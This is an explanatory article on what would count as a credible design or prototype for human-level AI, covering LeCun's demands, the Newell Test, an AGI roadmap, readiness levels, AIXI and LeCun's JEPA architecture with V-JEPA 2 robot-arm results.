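# What would count as a credible design or prototype for human-level AI, and how progress toward it is judged

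## What are people asking for when they ask for a design for human-level AI?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do, and learn to do, the mental tasks that people can. Building one has been a goal of computer science since the 1950s, though researchers have never agreed on exactly what would count as one. Many use the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) for much the same thing, an AI that is highly capable across a broad range of tasks. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, some researchers have argued that existing systems are an early form of human-level AI. Others reply that nobody has even a credible design for it.

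The best known of these sceptics is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made the statements that gave the argument its present form.

### LeCun's demand, 2023 to 2024

LeCun has made this demand several times, in different words. On 5 February 2023 he posted on Twitter that the field was nowhere near "Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI", which would have to come before human-level AI. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reprints the post. That spring, in a Twitter argument about whether AI could threaten humanity, he told the physicist Max Tegmark that "until we have a semi credible design, we are discussing the sex of angels". The sex of angels is a stock example of a debate that cannot be settled. A comment under Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*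 (2023) quotes the line.

In an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, LeCun said the debate on existential risk (here, the risk that AI wipes out humanity) is "very premature" without "a design for a system that can even rival a cat" in its capacity to learn. The press picked up this version. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, which dates the interview to 19 October, and Business Insider both quote the same sentence.

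In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that we need to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Yann LeCun replied on X that first someone would need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for anything smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* gives the date and occasion, citing the Wall Street Journal. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* quotes more of the post, including a comparison with the aircraft of 1925.

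LeCun's requests changed between 2023 and 2024. In the spring of 2023 he wanted a design for human-level AI and would have accepted a half-believable one. In October the standard was only a cat's ability to learn. By May 2024 a hint of a design was enough, but the machine had to be smarter than a cat, and it is unclear what that covers. A robot that learned new tricks as fast as a kitten would have met the October request but not the spring one. LeCun did not say in any of these statements what a design is.

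### Theory, blueprint, prototype and roadmap

A person who asks for a design for human-level AI may want a theory, a general account of why such a machine would work and what would limit it. They may want a blueprint detailed enough that a competent team could try to build from it. They may want a prototype, a working system that shows the essential abilities, even if only on a small scale or unreliably. Or they may accept a roadmap, an ordered list of steps toward the goal that can leave open how to complete each one.

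In the May 2024 post, LeCun wrote that worrying now about controlling superhuman AI is like worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound, when nobody had invented the turbojet or flown the Atlantic non-stop. He was wrong about the Atlantic, which Alcock and Brown crossed without stopping in June 1919. Whether anyone had a design for a turbojet in 1925 depends on what "design" means.

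Maxime Guillaume patented a turbojet in France in 1921. His design had the main parts in the right order: a compressor to squeeze the incoming air, a chamber to burn fuel in it, a turbine to drive the compressor, and a jet of hot gas out of the back. Nobody built it, because no compressor of the day was nearly good enough. In 1926 Alan Griffith, at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, supplied some of the missing theory. The blades in existing machines wasted energy because they were stalling, as a wing does when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and Griffith worked out how to shape them as wings. Frank Whittle, a young air force officer, filed his own patent in January 1930, but the Air Ministry thought the idea impractical. His company ran a prototype engine on a test bench in April 1937, though it raced out of control on fuel that had pooled inside it. A British aircraft flew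 on a Whittle engine in May 1941, nearly two years after Hans von Ohain's engine had powered a Heinkel aircraft in Germany.

In 1925 there was a patent for a jet engine, but little theory and no prototype. A roadmap would have been the easiest thing to supply. Any well-informed engineer could have correctly listed the steps: an efficient compressor, an alloy that stays strong when red hot, steady combustion, a bench run and flight. But the list would not have helped anyone build an efficient compressor.

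LeCun's complaints about AI touch on all four. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he told the Financial Times human-like AI still needs several "conceptual breakthroughs", which points to missing theory. A "design for a system" sounds more like a blueprint, and elsewhere in 2023 he also asked for basic demonstrations, which means a prototype. In 2022 he had sketched an architecture with six modules and many open questions. He also has a roadmap. According to The Decoder, its late stages are to train capable systems in many environments and tasks, to fine-tune them for particular jobs, and then, at stage seven, to realise one day that they are smarter than people in almost every area. Nobody can carry out stage seven, because it describes having already succeeded.

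A list of requirements is also easy to mistake for a design. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input such as video, have lasting memory, plan actions to fulfil an objective, and are controllable and safe by construction. An engineer would call this a specification, because it gives criteria for checking a finished machine but no method for building one.

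Much of the disagreement comes from people answering a request that nobody made. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed "sparks" of AGI. That is a claim about a prototype, and the lack of a theory does not refute it, just as gaps in the theory of combustion did not stop Whittle's engine from running. LeCun's direct answer, that the models of the day could not plan or really reason, addresses the claim, and tests can support or refute that answer as the models change. His demand for a design is separate, and a better test score would not satisfy it unless he accepts a working system in place of an explanation.

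### Language models, world models and self-supervised learning

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that developers train to predict text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that followed, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and rises steeply as *p* approaches 0. The training program nudges each parameter in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs again. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that LeCun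 called this approach "kind of a hack" in an October 2024 lecture at Columbia University. Developers usually go on to train the model to follow instructions, reason before it answers and use tools such as web search. "Next-word predictor" accurately describes the first stage of training and the form of the output, but one can infer little from it about what the finished system can do.

A world model is what a system uses internally to predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. LeCun said at Columbia that its role is to "predict what the outcome of a series of actions is going to be". It takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the next state, then repeats this for each further action. A planning program can then try out many sequences of actions without moving anything, score each predicted outcome against a goal and carry out the best sequence.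 People do something similar when they work out how to get a sofa round a stair landing before they lift it. The method also has uses in science, medicine and industry. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a model that predicts how a chemical compound will behave. A program can use the model to search for changes that would give the compound a desired property, and LeCun sees the same use in treating patients and controlling industrial processes. He doubts that text alone can supply such a model, and in a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* he said that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. Other researchers think that a network has to form some model of the world to predict text well.

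Self-supervised learning lets a network acquire this kind of knowledge without a human teacher. Older image classifiers learned from photographs that people had labelled one at a time. In self-supervised learning, the developer hides part of the data and the network predicts it, with the hidden part serving as the correct answer. In the first stage of LLM training, for example, the hidden part is the next token. By 2024 the method had "taken over the world", in the words of LeCun's slides, for images, video and speech as well as text. Video is harder to predict than text. A vocabulary is a finite list, so the network can assign a probability to every entry, but there is no usable list of all the possible next frames. A curtain can move in countless ways, and a network that must output a single picture minimizes its error by averaging them, which produces a blur. LeCun's remedy, the joint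 embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the missing part instead of its pixels.

### How high is human level?

LeCun dislikes the term AGI. "Human intelligence is not generalized at all," he said at Columbia; people are specialists, and they can consider only the problems they are able to imagine. The term "human-level" avoids that argument, but someone still has to define the level. For example, they would have to decide whether a machine is human-level if it passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and needs ten thousand games to learn a board game that a child picks up in an afternoon.

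An AI system that passes the bar exam is far ahead of the average adult on law, since most adults would fail it, but it may be behind a good lawyer, because an exam is a small part of legal work. No human has ever met the standard of being an expert in every field at once. The choice of standard also affects forecasts. The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) recounts that in spring 2024 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia suggested AGI would arrive within five years, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said three, and Elon Musk named the end of 2025. Musk meant a machine smarter than the smartest human, while Huang meant one that could pass the tests people take. Some of the gap between their dates must come from this difference in definition.

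LeCun's favourite examples are nearly all physical. In his Harvard slides, he wrote that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go. Defining human-level AI by mental tasks isn't enough reason to set these examples aside, because clearing a table takes perception and planning as well as hands. If a robot drops the plates, the failure alone doesn't show whether it has a poor gripper or a poor understanding of how plates behave.

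In the board game example, the machine may beat the child every time after playing its ten thousand games, so it passes on skill but fails badly on speed of learning. Researchers call speed of learning sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. LeCun's driving example is mainly about sample efficiency. A self-driving car that matched a human driver would still not have learned the way the teenager did, and he said at Columbia that existing ones "cheat". However, the comparison depends heavily on whether the teenager's 17 years of watching things move before the first lesson count as training. The same question applies to an LLM that picks up a new task from two examples after reading much of the internet.

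### Knowing how to build one and knowing one when it comes

Arguments about designs often conflate two questions: whether anyone knows how to build human-level AI, and whether anyone could recognise it. LeCun did this in February 2024, when he noted that the largest LLMs had about as many parameters as a cat's brain has synapses, yet were not as smart as a cat, and concluded that "we are missing something conceptually big". His premise is about recognising intelligence, while his conclusion is about building it. The conclusion follows only if the comparison is fair, and Language Log raised two doubts about that: a synapse is much more complicated than a parameter, and "smart" covers many abilities, including some, such as summarising the news, that LLMs have and cats lack.

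People can recognise an ability without knowing how to build it. Anyone can see that a cat is good at leaping onto a narrow shelf, but this gives an engineer almost no help in reproducing the skill. A laboratory might also reach human-level AI by enlarging and retraining the systems it already has, without a written design that LeCun would have accepted. Critics could then deny that the result was human-level, because they had in mind an expert where the laboratory meant an average adult, or quick learning where it meant skill. Whittle's jet engine did not face this kind of dispute, because people on the airfield in May 1941 could see that an aircraft with no propeller had taken off.

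## What makes a proposed design credible?

LeCun asked for a credible design but did not list what would make one credible. Other researchers had drawn up such lists long before, for theories of the human mind, AI systems and technology in general.

### Newell's requirements for a mind

Allen Newell, who helped to found AI in the 1950s and later worked on the psychology of thinking, complained that psychologists explained one experiment at a time and neglected the whole mind. A theory of short-term memory might correctly predict which words people recall from a list, but Newell wanted to know whether a person with that kind of memory could function at all. If the theory implied that nobody could follow a story while reading it, the theory was wrong. In 1980 and 1990 he published slightly different lists of what any account of the whole mind must cover.

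John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University reduced these to twelve criteria in 2003 and called the result the Newell Test. Nine require a mind to be flexible enough to learn almost any task, work at human speed, act in ways that serve its needs, use a vast store of knowledge, cope with the unexpected, combine what it knows, use language, have some awareness of itself, and learn. The other three apply to human minds in particular, which evolved, develop in a child, and run on a brain, so a machine doesn't have to meet them.

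Anderson and Lebiere suggested a way to check most of the criteria. They proposed checking language with the reading tests that schools and colleges already give. To check how a system copes with the unexpected, they wanted to put it in surroundings its makers did not control. Newell's program, Soar, had done something like this when it played pilots in an Air Force simulation with 5,000 participants, some of them human.

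They then graded two approaches. Classical connectionism, the ancestor of today's neural networks, models the mind as a web of simple units whose connections change with experience. ACT-R, their own theory, is a computer model that combines explicit if-then rules with numbers that determine which rule runs and which memory it retrieves. They thought it improper to grade their own theory against a competitor, so they graded each approach only relative to itself, giving it one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Half of the grades were as follows.

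| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | Worse | Best | Every step in ACT-R takes a stated time; connectionist models tie their steps to real time arbitrarily |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed | New learning can overwrite old in a network; nobody had modelled performance in ACT-R with anything like a person's knowledge |
| Language | Better | Worse | Connectionists had a worked-out account of language; ACT-R had models of scattered parts |
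| Learning | Better | Better | Each explained kinds of learning that the other did not |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst | Neither had much to say about how the mind evolved |
| Running on a brain | Best | Worse | Connectionism took a strong position on how brains do it; ACT-R had a partial one |

A theory could earn a high grade here without doing well. Anderson and Lebiere graded connectionism "better" for language, even though they thought its models were "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college entrance test. Much larger neural networks now do well on the SAT.

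In *Poppering the Newell test*, the psychologist Taatgen objected that the test rewards breadth when it should weed out false predictions. The worry is that a sufficiently flexible program can produce something for every criterion. ACT-R partly answers this objection because it predicts that nobody can press a button within a tenth of a second of seeing a signal, or add and multiply at the same time as fast as they can do either alone. People do seem to have these limits, and a person who reliably beat them would count against the theory.

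### A roadmap without an agreed route

In October 2009, AGI researchers met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to plan a way to human-level AI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes the results. The researchers took their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who had said that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. He wanted researchers to start with a system that could be taught, rather than build a separate machine for each job.

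The group borrowed its requirements, with small changes, from John Laird and Robert Wray. Eight describe the machine's situation. Its surroundings are complex and keep changing, it cannot rely on a fixed catalogue of objects, other agents affect how well it does, its computing power is limited, and it exists for a long time. Twelve more describe the machine itself. It must, for example, hold beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, know something about its own thinking, learn as it goes along, and take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, fails that last requirement because its programmers would have had to rebuild much of it for any other problem. Laird and Wray warned that a partial prototype, which meets only some of the requirements, may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing the ones it already meets.

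Each milestone on the roadmap is a scenario that combines a setting with a set of tasks. In one, a machine learns video games that its developers have never seen, using the picture, sound and score. In others, it attends a preschool as a robot or a simulated child, works through the grade-school reading curriculum, or watches a cartoon and retells the story. In another, it joins a real high-school class as a figure on a screen. Hidden staff may handle speech recognition so that researchers can study the machine's reasoning before anyone has solved speech. In the Wozniak test, named after the co-founder of Apple, a robot must get itself invited into an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make coffee the way the householder likes it. The article counts seven scenarios but describes only these six; the seventh on its map is Nilsson's goal.

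Adams and colleagues say they did not agree on a definition of general intelligence. They also had trouble choosing a starting point, since approaches differ in where they begin, and settled on the development of a human child. They left the order of the steps open, because any fixed order would have favoured one group of researchers. Those who work on robots that learn like infants want perception and movement first, while those who work with logic prefer to begin with language and inference. They doubted that their requirements were either necessary or sufficient. As a rule of thumb for measuring progress, they suggested that a system that did well in half of their 14 areas of competence, across several scenarios, would show "very substantial progress", and one that did well in 90 per cent would be close to human-level AI.

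They also saw that a developer could cheat by writing a separate narrow program for each task, plus a switch that picks the right one, and so complete the whole list without building anything general. To prevent this, they set broad families of tasks, in settings chosen from a wide range, and included many tasks that require learning.

The group misjudged which steps were hard. It thought that even Pong, the simple bat-and-ball game from 1972, might be too hard to start with. By the end of 2013, the London company DeepMind had a neural network that learned Pong from the screen image and beat a skilled human player.

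### Nine steps from principle to product

Technology readiness levels are an older way to describe how far an idea has come. NASA devised them for planning space projects, and the European Union adapted them for research funding. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 2 they have worked out a possible use. At level 3 an experiment shows that the critical parts can work, and at level 4 a set of parts works together in a laboratory. At levels 5 and 6 the technology works in realistic or simulated conditions, first as components and then as a prototype. At level 7 a prototype works in the real setting, at level 8 the finished system passes its tests and certification, and at level 9 it is in ordinary use. On this scale Guillaume's jet patent of 1921 was at about level 2, Whittle's bench run of 1937 at level 4 and the flight of 1941 at level 7.

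Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, applied the scale to AI for the European Commission and found that they could not give a technology a single number. A robot that vacuums floors was at level 9, because people were buying it. A robot that does one job involving varied household objects, such as folding laundry, was at level 3, and one that could do cleaning in general was at level 1. They therefore charted each technology's readiness against its generality, and for most technologies, readiness fell as generality increased. Virtual assistants scored 9 for set, typed questions on a single subject, 7 to 9 for spoken questions on many subjects, and 1 to 3 for open conversation with an assistant that knows its user and anticipates their needs.

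These charts make it harder to pass off a narrow success as a general one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that funders who demand a high readiness level push researchers toward one carefully chosen problem on which their method happens to work. Test scores can mislead in the same way. A face recognition system that is right 70 per cent of the time might look ready for some uses, but if nearly all its errors come from blurred pictures, it isn't ready for use on blurred pictures.

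The ratings are expert judgements and go out of date. The second edition, *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), rated reasoning and common sense in language models between levels 1 and 3, and called high-quality automatic translation of any kind of text a "utopia" for the short or medium term. Within about two years, companies were selling language models trained specifically to reason. A readiness level records what the best team has shown so far, so a low one is weak evidence that the next step will take a long time.

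### Six tests for a design

Put together, these sources suggest six questions to ask of any proposed design.

1. Does it name a mechanism for every ability it needs? This comes from Newell, who asked theorists to face all his criteria and not pick the convenient ones, and from the requirements of Laird and Wray. "The system will learn common sense" names an ability. A mechanism would say what the system learns from and what changes inside it when it does.
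2. Can it run on computing power and data that someone could obtain? Newell's demand for human speed covers learning as well as acting, and Anderson and Lebiere remarked that a skill is no use if it takes a lifetime to acquire. The roadmap likewise assumes limited computing resources.
3. Does a small version work? Readiness levels 3 and 4 ask for this.
4. Does it improve with scale? Anderson and Lebiere wanted to know how a system's performance changes as its store of knowledge grows, because success on small problems guarantees nothing about large ones. Some AI researchers rely on this kind of improvement as a route to human level that needs no theory.
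5. Does it beat simpler rivals? Adams and colleagues wanted common scenarios so that researchers could compare approaches, and the bundle of narrow programs with a switch is one rival that any general design ought to beat.
6. Did its authors say in advance what would refute it? This is Taatgen's point.

Some of the tests are easier to meet than others. A diagram with a box for each ability can appear to pass the first test, so it matters whether anyone has built the components it shows.

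### AIXI, a complete definition that nobody can run

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter began publishing his theory of an ideal agent, AIXI, in 2000. Few proposals are as complete or as precise. It is easiest to approach through a measure of intelligence that he published in 2007 with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

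Here π is the agent, a rule that maps everything the agent has seen and done so far to its next action. An environment μ receives each action and sends back an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total reward capped at 1 in each. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's score.

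The formula therefore adds up the agent's reward in every possible world, giving simpler worlds more weight. A world that a 10-bit program can simulate has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that plays only chess scores close to zero, since chess is a tiny part of E. The measure counts reward regardless of how the agent earned it, whereas François Chollet's later definition of intelligence is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

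Nobody can calculate a score exactly, because no program can compute K. If one could, then a program perhaps a few thousand bits long could go through all environments in order, compute K for each, and simulate the first whose K is above a million. That would contradict the definition of K, by which no program shorter than a million bits can simulate that environment.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It uses this weighted mixture to predict what would follow from each action it could take, and each action after that, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a proof, adapted from Hutter,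 that the squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2 over a life of any length, where K(μ) is the number of bits needed to describe the world. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693, so AIXI cannot keep making large errors forever.

Running AIXI is impossible. Weighing the programs requires determining which of them reproduce the agent's experience. A program that has printed nothing for a year may be stuck in a loop, or it may be about to print the right thing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which, and AIXI's choice depends on the answer for infinitely many programs. Running a computer for longer would give a better estimate of that choice, but there would be no way to determine how close the estimate was. Veness and colleagues therefore call AIXI "only asymptotically computable".

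Looking ahead is a separate problem, finite but enormous. With four possible actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, each step can go 64 ways, so ten steps can produce 64^10, or about a billion billion, possible futures.

Veness and colleagues replaced both parts with approximations that a computer can run. They used prediction suffix trees in place of all possible programs. These trees predict the next bit of experience from a fixed number of the most recent bits, and a known algorithm can average over every tree up to a given depth without listing them. To look ahead, their agent samples some possible futures at random and spends more of its time on the promising ones. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, had already worked well in programs for the board game Go. The agent did well on what they call "toy problem domains", which ranged from simple games in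 which everything is visible to small problems in which part of the situation is hidden. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

AIXI does unusually well on the first of the six tests because it offers one mechanism, prediction plus search, for every ability. But it treats vision and language as whatever patterns of prediction and action earn reward, so an engineer learns nothing from it about how to build vision. AIXI fails the second test outright, and no future hardware will change that.

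The small version of AIXI works on toy problems, but it differs from AIXI in more than memory. Its fixed-depth suffix tree can use only a recent stretch of experience, whereas AIXI considers every rule that a program can express. The agent's success is therefore partly due to the parts substituted for AIXI's own. Veness and colleagues proposed ways to extend the method to much larger problems, but success on toy problems is little evidence that these extensions would work. Simpler methods soon achieved more. By 2015, DeepMind's neural network, which was not designed to approximate AIXI, had learned dozens of Atari games from the screen. Joel Veness and David Silver worked on both projects.

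The sixth test hardly applies to AIXI itself, because no experiment could contradict a theorem about an ideal agent. It applies more to the approximation. If that agent keeps predicting badly, the mathematics implies that none of the models available to it was good. Researchers would then have reason to look for a richer set of models, but the failure wouldn't be evidence against the theory.

Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power, which can guide the design of practical agents. In the terms used earlier, AIXI is a theory and not a blueprint. Adams and colleagues doubt that it is a theory of the right kind of intelligence, because people do not perform equally well in all possible worlds. Human intelligence is biased toward the kind of world in which people grow up, and nobody has managed to describe that kind of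 world mathematically.

### Building without a blueprint

One objection to demanding any of this is that evolution produced human intelligence with no theory, plan or list of requirements, and engineers have often done without a theory too. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the beginnings of a theory of heat engines until 1824. John Smeaton improved the engine without one. He built a small test engine, changed one part at a time and measured the results, and by the 1770s he had roughly doubled the work that an engine of Newcomen's type could get out of a given amount of coal. Someone who concluded in 1711 that nobody was about to build a steam engine, because there was no credible theory of steam power, would have been wrong.

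The objection shows that a system can succeed without passing the first test. It can have an ability that its makers cannot explain, and they may find the mechanism later or never. But without an explanation, they lose foresight, such as knowing how far the design can be improved. Smeaton could see that his changes to the steam engine helped, but Carnot later showed that every heat engine's efficiency has a limit.

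The tests of cost, small versions and rivals still apply, and the brain's evolution was subject to similar constraints. Every ancestor of the human brain had to work well enough to keep its owner alive on the food available and in competition with other animals. But evolution also took hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals. Anyone who proposes to reach human-level AI by a similar search has to show that a laboratory could afford it, so the cost test is harder for them than for someone with a blueprint.

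Improvement with scale matters more when there is no theory, because past improvement is then the main reason to expect the next version to be better. That reason is fallible, since past improvement doesn't show where the trend will stop.

A weaker form of the sixth test still applies when a design has no theory behind it. Newcomen had no theory to refute, but a mine owner could still specify how much water the engine had to raise per load of coal before he would pay for it. Similarly, a laboratory that enlarges its models without knowing why they work can state in advance that failing at a particular task by a particular date would count against its approach.

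## How much of LeCun's proposed design has been built?

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) described a machine that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, then use that knowledge to plan. He published this design the year before he began asking other people for one. The 62-page paper reports no experiments. LeCun called it a position paper and thought that making the design work would probably take many years. Researchers at Meta, New York University and elsewhere have since built parts of the design, working mostly on the world model.

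### The six modules

LeCun divided the machine into six modules. Suppose the machine is a household robot that has to carry a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room.

The perception module turns the camera image into a state, a list of numbers that summarises what matters for the task. The world model estimates what the camera cannot see and predicts how the state will change, on its own or because of the robot's actions. The actor proposes sequences of actions.

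The cost module rates each state with a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the robot's level of discomfort, so lower is better. Part of this number, the intrinsic cost, comes from rules that the designers fix in advance and learning cannot change. It might rise when the battery runs low or when too much force presses on the arm. The rest comes from the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the robot heads for its charger before the battery is flat.

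The short-term memory records each state with its time and intrinsic cost. The critic trains on these records by taking an old state and predicting the cost that the memory stored a little later. The memory also tracks where things are. When the robot carries the bottle out, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms have to change.

The configurator sets up the other five modules for the task. For the bottle job, it would adjust perception to pick out bottles, change the weight of each part of the cost, and divide the job into subgoals such as gripping the bottle. LeCun wanted one adjustable world model instead of a separate model for every skill, so that what the robot learned about bottles would also help it with vases. With only one world model, though, the robot can plan only one task at a time.

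LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in the module's input would change its output. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each module can then pass this information back to the modules that supply its input. The same calculation can therefore both train the networks and improve a plan.

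### One planning cycle

To plan, the robot goes through these steps.

1. Perception encodes the scene *x* as a starting state: s[0] = Enc(x).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts each state from the state and action before it: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module rates every predicted state and adds up the ratings: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
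5. The actor alters the actions to lower F, and steps 3 and 4 run again until it has found a cheap sequence.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks at the scene again and returns to step 1.

Control engineers have planned this way for decades and call it model-predictive control. They have usually written the equations for steps 3 and 4 themselves, whereas LeCun's machine would learn the predictions and part of the cost. Looking again after each action keeps small errors from building up. If the hand ends up a centimetre to the left of where the model predicted, the next plan starts from where the hand actually is.

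All this takes a lot of computing, so LeCun added a second network that trains on finished plans until it can go straight from a state to an action. He compares the two ways of acting to the slow and fast thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. With practice, for example, a driver no longer has to think through every gear change.

### Why a JEPA predicts summaries, and how it can fail

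A JEPA avoids the blur of pixel-by-pixel prediction by predicting summaries. One encoder summarises the input so far, another summarises what comes next, and a predictor estimates the second summary from the first. The training error is the distance between the predicted summary and the actual one. In a video of a moving car, the summaries can keep the car's position and speed but omit the fluttering of roadside leaves, which nobody can predict.

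Whether the car turns left or right is harder to handle, because it matters but nobody can predict it from the earlier video. LeCun gives the predictor an extra input, *z*, which might be 0 for left and 1 for right. Running the predictor once with each value produces a prediction for each turn.

A JEPA learns to predict summaries produced by an encoder that is still in training, so the easiest way to make every prediction right is to give every scene the same summary. If a sunset and a car crash are both encoded as a row of zeros, for example, the predictor can output zeros every time and always be correct. Researchers call this problem representation collapse. Pixel prediction does not have it because the correct answer comes from the camera.

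One remedy is to also train on mismatched pairs, such as the start of one video and the end of another, and penalise the system when it treats them as a match. LeCun argued against relying on this, because the number of mismatched pairs needed can grow exponentially with the length of the summary. He preferred VICReg, a method he had helped to develop. It requires each number in the summary to vary by at least a set amount across a batch of examples, which rules out a constant summary. It also pushes the numbers to vary independently, since otherwise a network could satisfy the first rule by encoding the same fact in every number. The information in the extra input *z* must also be limited. If *z* can hold as much information as the summary itself, it can contain the answer, and the predictor learns nothing.

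For long plans, LeCun proposed stacking JEPAs so that an upper level predicts far ahead in coarse terms and a lower level predicts the next moments in detail. A driver, for example, can predict fairly well that the car will have reached the station in twenty minutes, but not where in the lane it will be. The upper level would plan a commute as a drive to the station followed by a train ride. Each stage would become a subgoal for the level below, which would divide it further, until the lowest level controlled muscles or motors. LeCun's list of what was missing from his proposal began with whether anyone could build such a hierarchy and train it on video.

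### How new is it?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, complained in July 2022 that LeCun's paper repeated decades of earlier work, much of it his own, without citing the essential parts. In 1990 he had described a network that controls actions and a second network that predicts their results. The error passes back through the second network to improve the first. Soon afterwards he worked on networks that learn to propose subgoals. He and Daniel Prelinger also trained pairs of networks to produce descriptions that were informative but predictable from each other, which is close to the aim of a JEPA.

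LeCun had partly answered this in the paper, writing that other people had already formulated "almost all" of its ideas and claiming no priority for any of them. He traced the use of neural networks as models for control to the early 1990s, and cited Schmidhuber's 2018 work but not his 1990 work. He listed his main contributions as an overall design made of differentiable parts, the stacked JEPA, a family of methods for training it without mismatched pairs, and its use in planning.

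A design's age doesn't make it less credible. But if the main ideas were available in 1990, something else must have kept researchers from building it. The work since 2022 suggests they needed huge amounts of video, computers able to process it, and ways to train models on it without collapse.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Researchers at Meta first showed that models could learn just by predicting summaries. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a set of models that trained on video with no other objective and did especially well at recognising fine differences in motion. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, enlarged the system and connected it to a robot.

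Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with a billion parameters on 22 million videos, totaling more than a million hours. They cut each clip into small patches, hid some of them, and had the network predict summaries of the hidden patches. To prevent collapse, they used a different method from VICReg. A second copy of the encoder produced the correct summaries. Its parameters slowly followed those of the first, and the prediction error never adjusted them directly.

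Scale helped modestly. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, and more than tripling the size of the encoder added another 1.5. Longer training and longer, sharper clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an average accuracy of 88.2 per cent.

Watching videos doesn't teach a model what a robot's commands do, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The predictor used the arm's position, its next movement and a summary of the current frame to predict the summary of the frame a quarter of a second later. The recordings included failures, and the predictor received no labels for the task or whether it succeeded.

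Assran and colleagues then tested the program on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings, using one ordinary camera and no further training. They gave it a photograph of the goal. At each step the program sampled 800 possible movements, predicted the result of each, kept those whose predicted summaries were closest to the summary of the photograph, and sampled again around them. After ten rounds the robot made the best movement, and the camera took a new image for the next step. They compared the program with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the full collection from which their own 62 hours came.

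| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each success rate is an average over ten trials in each laboratory. The robot picked up and placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but succeeded in only 5 of 20 when the task was just to grasp it, even though picking it up requires grasping it. Differences in the starting positions and goal photographs may explain this. If so, the success rates depend a good deal on the set-up as well as the model.

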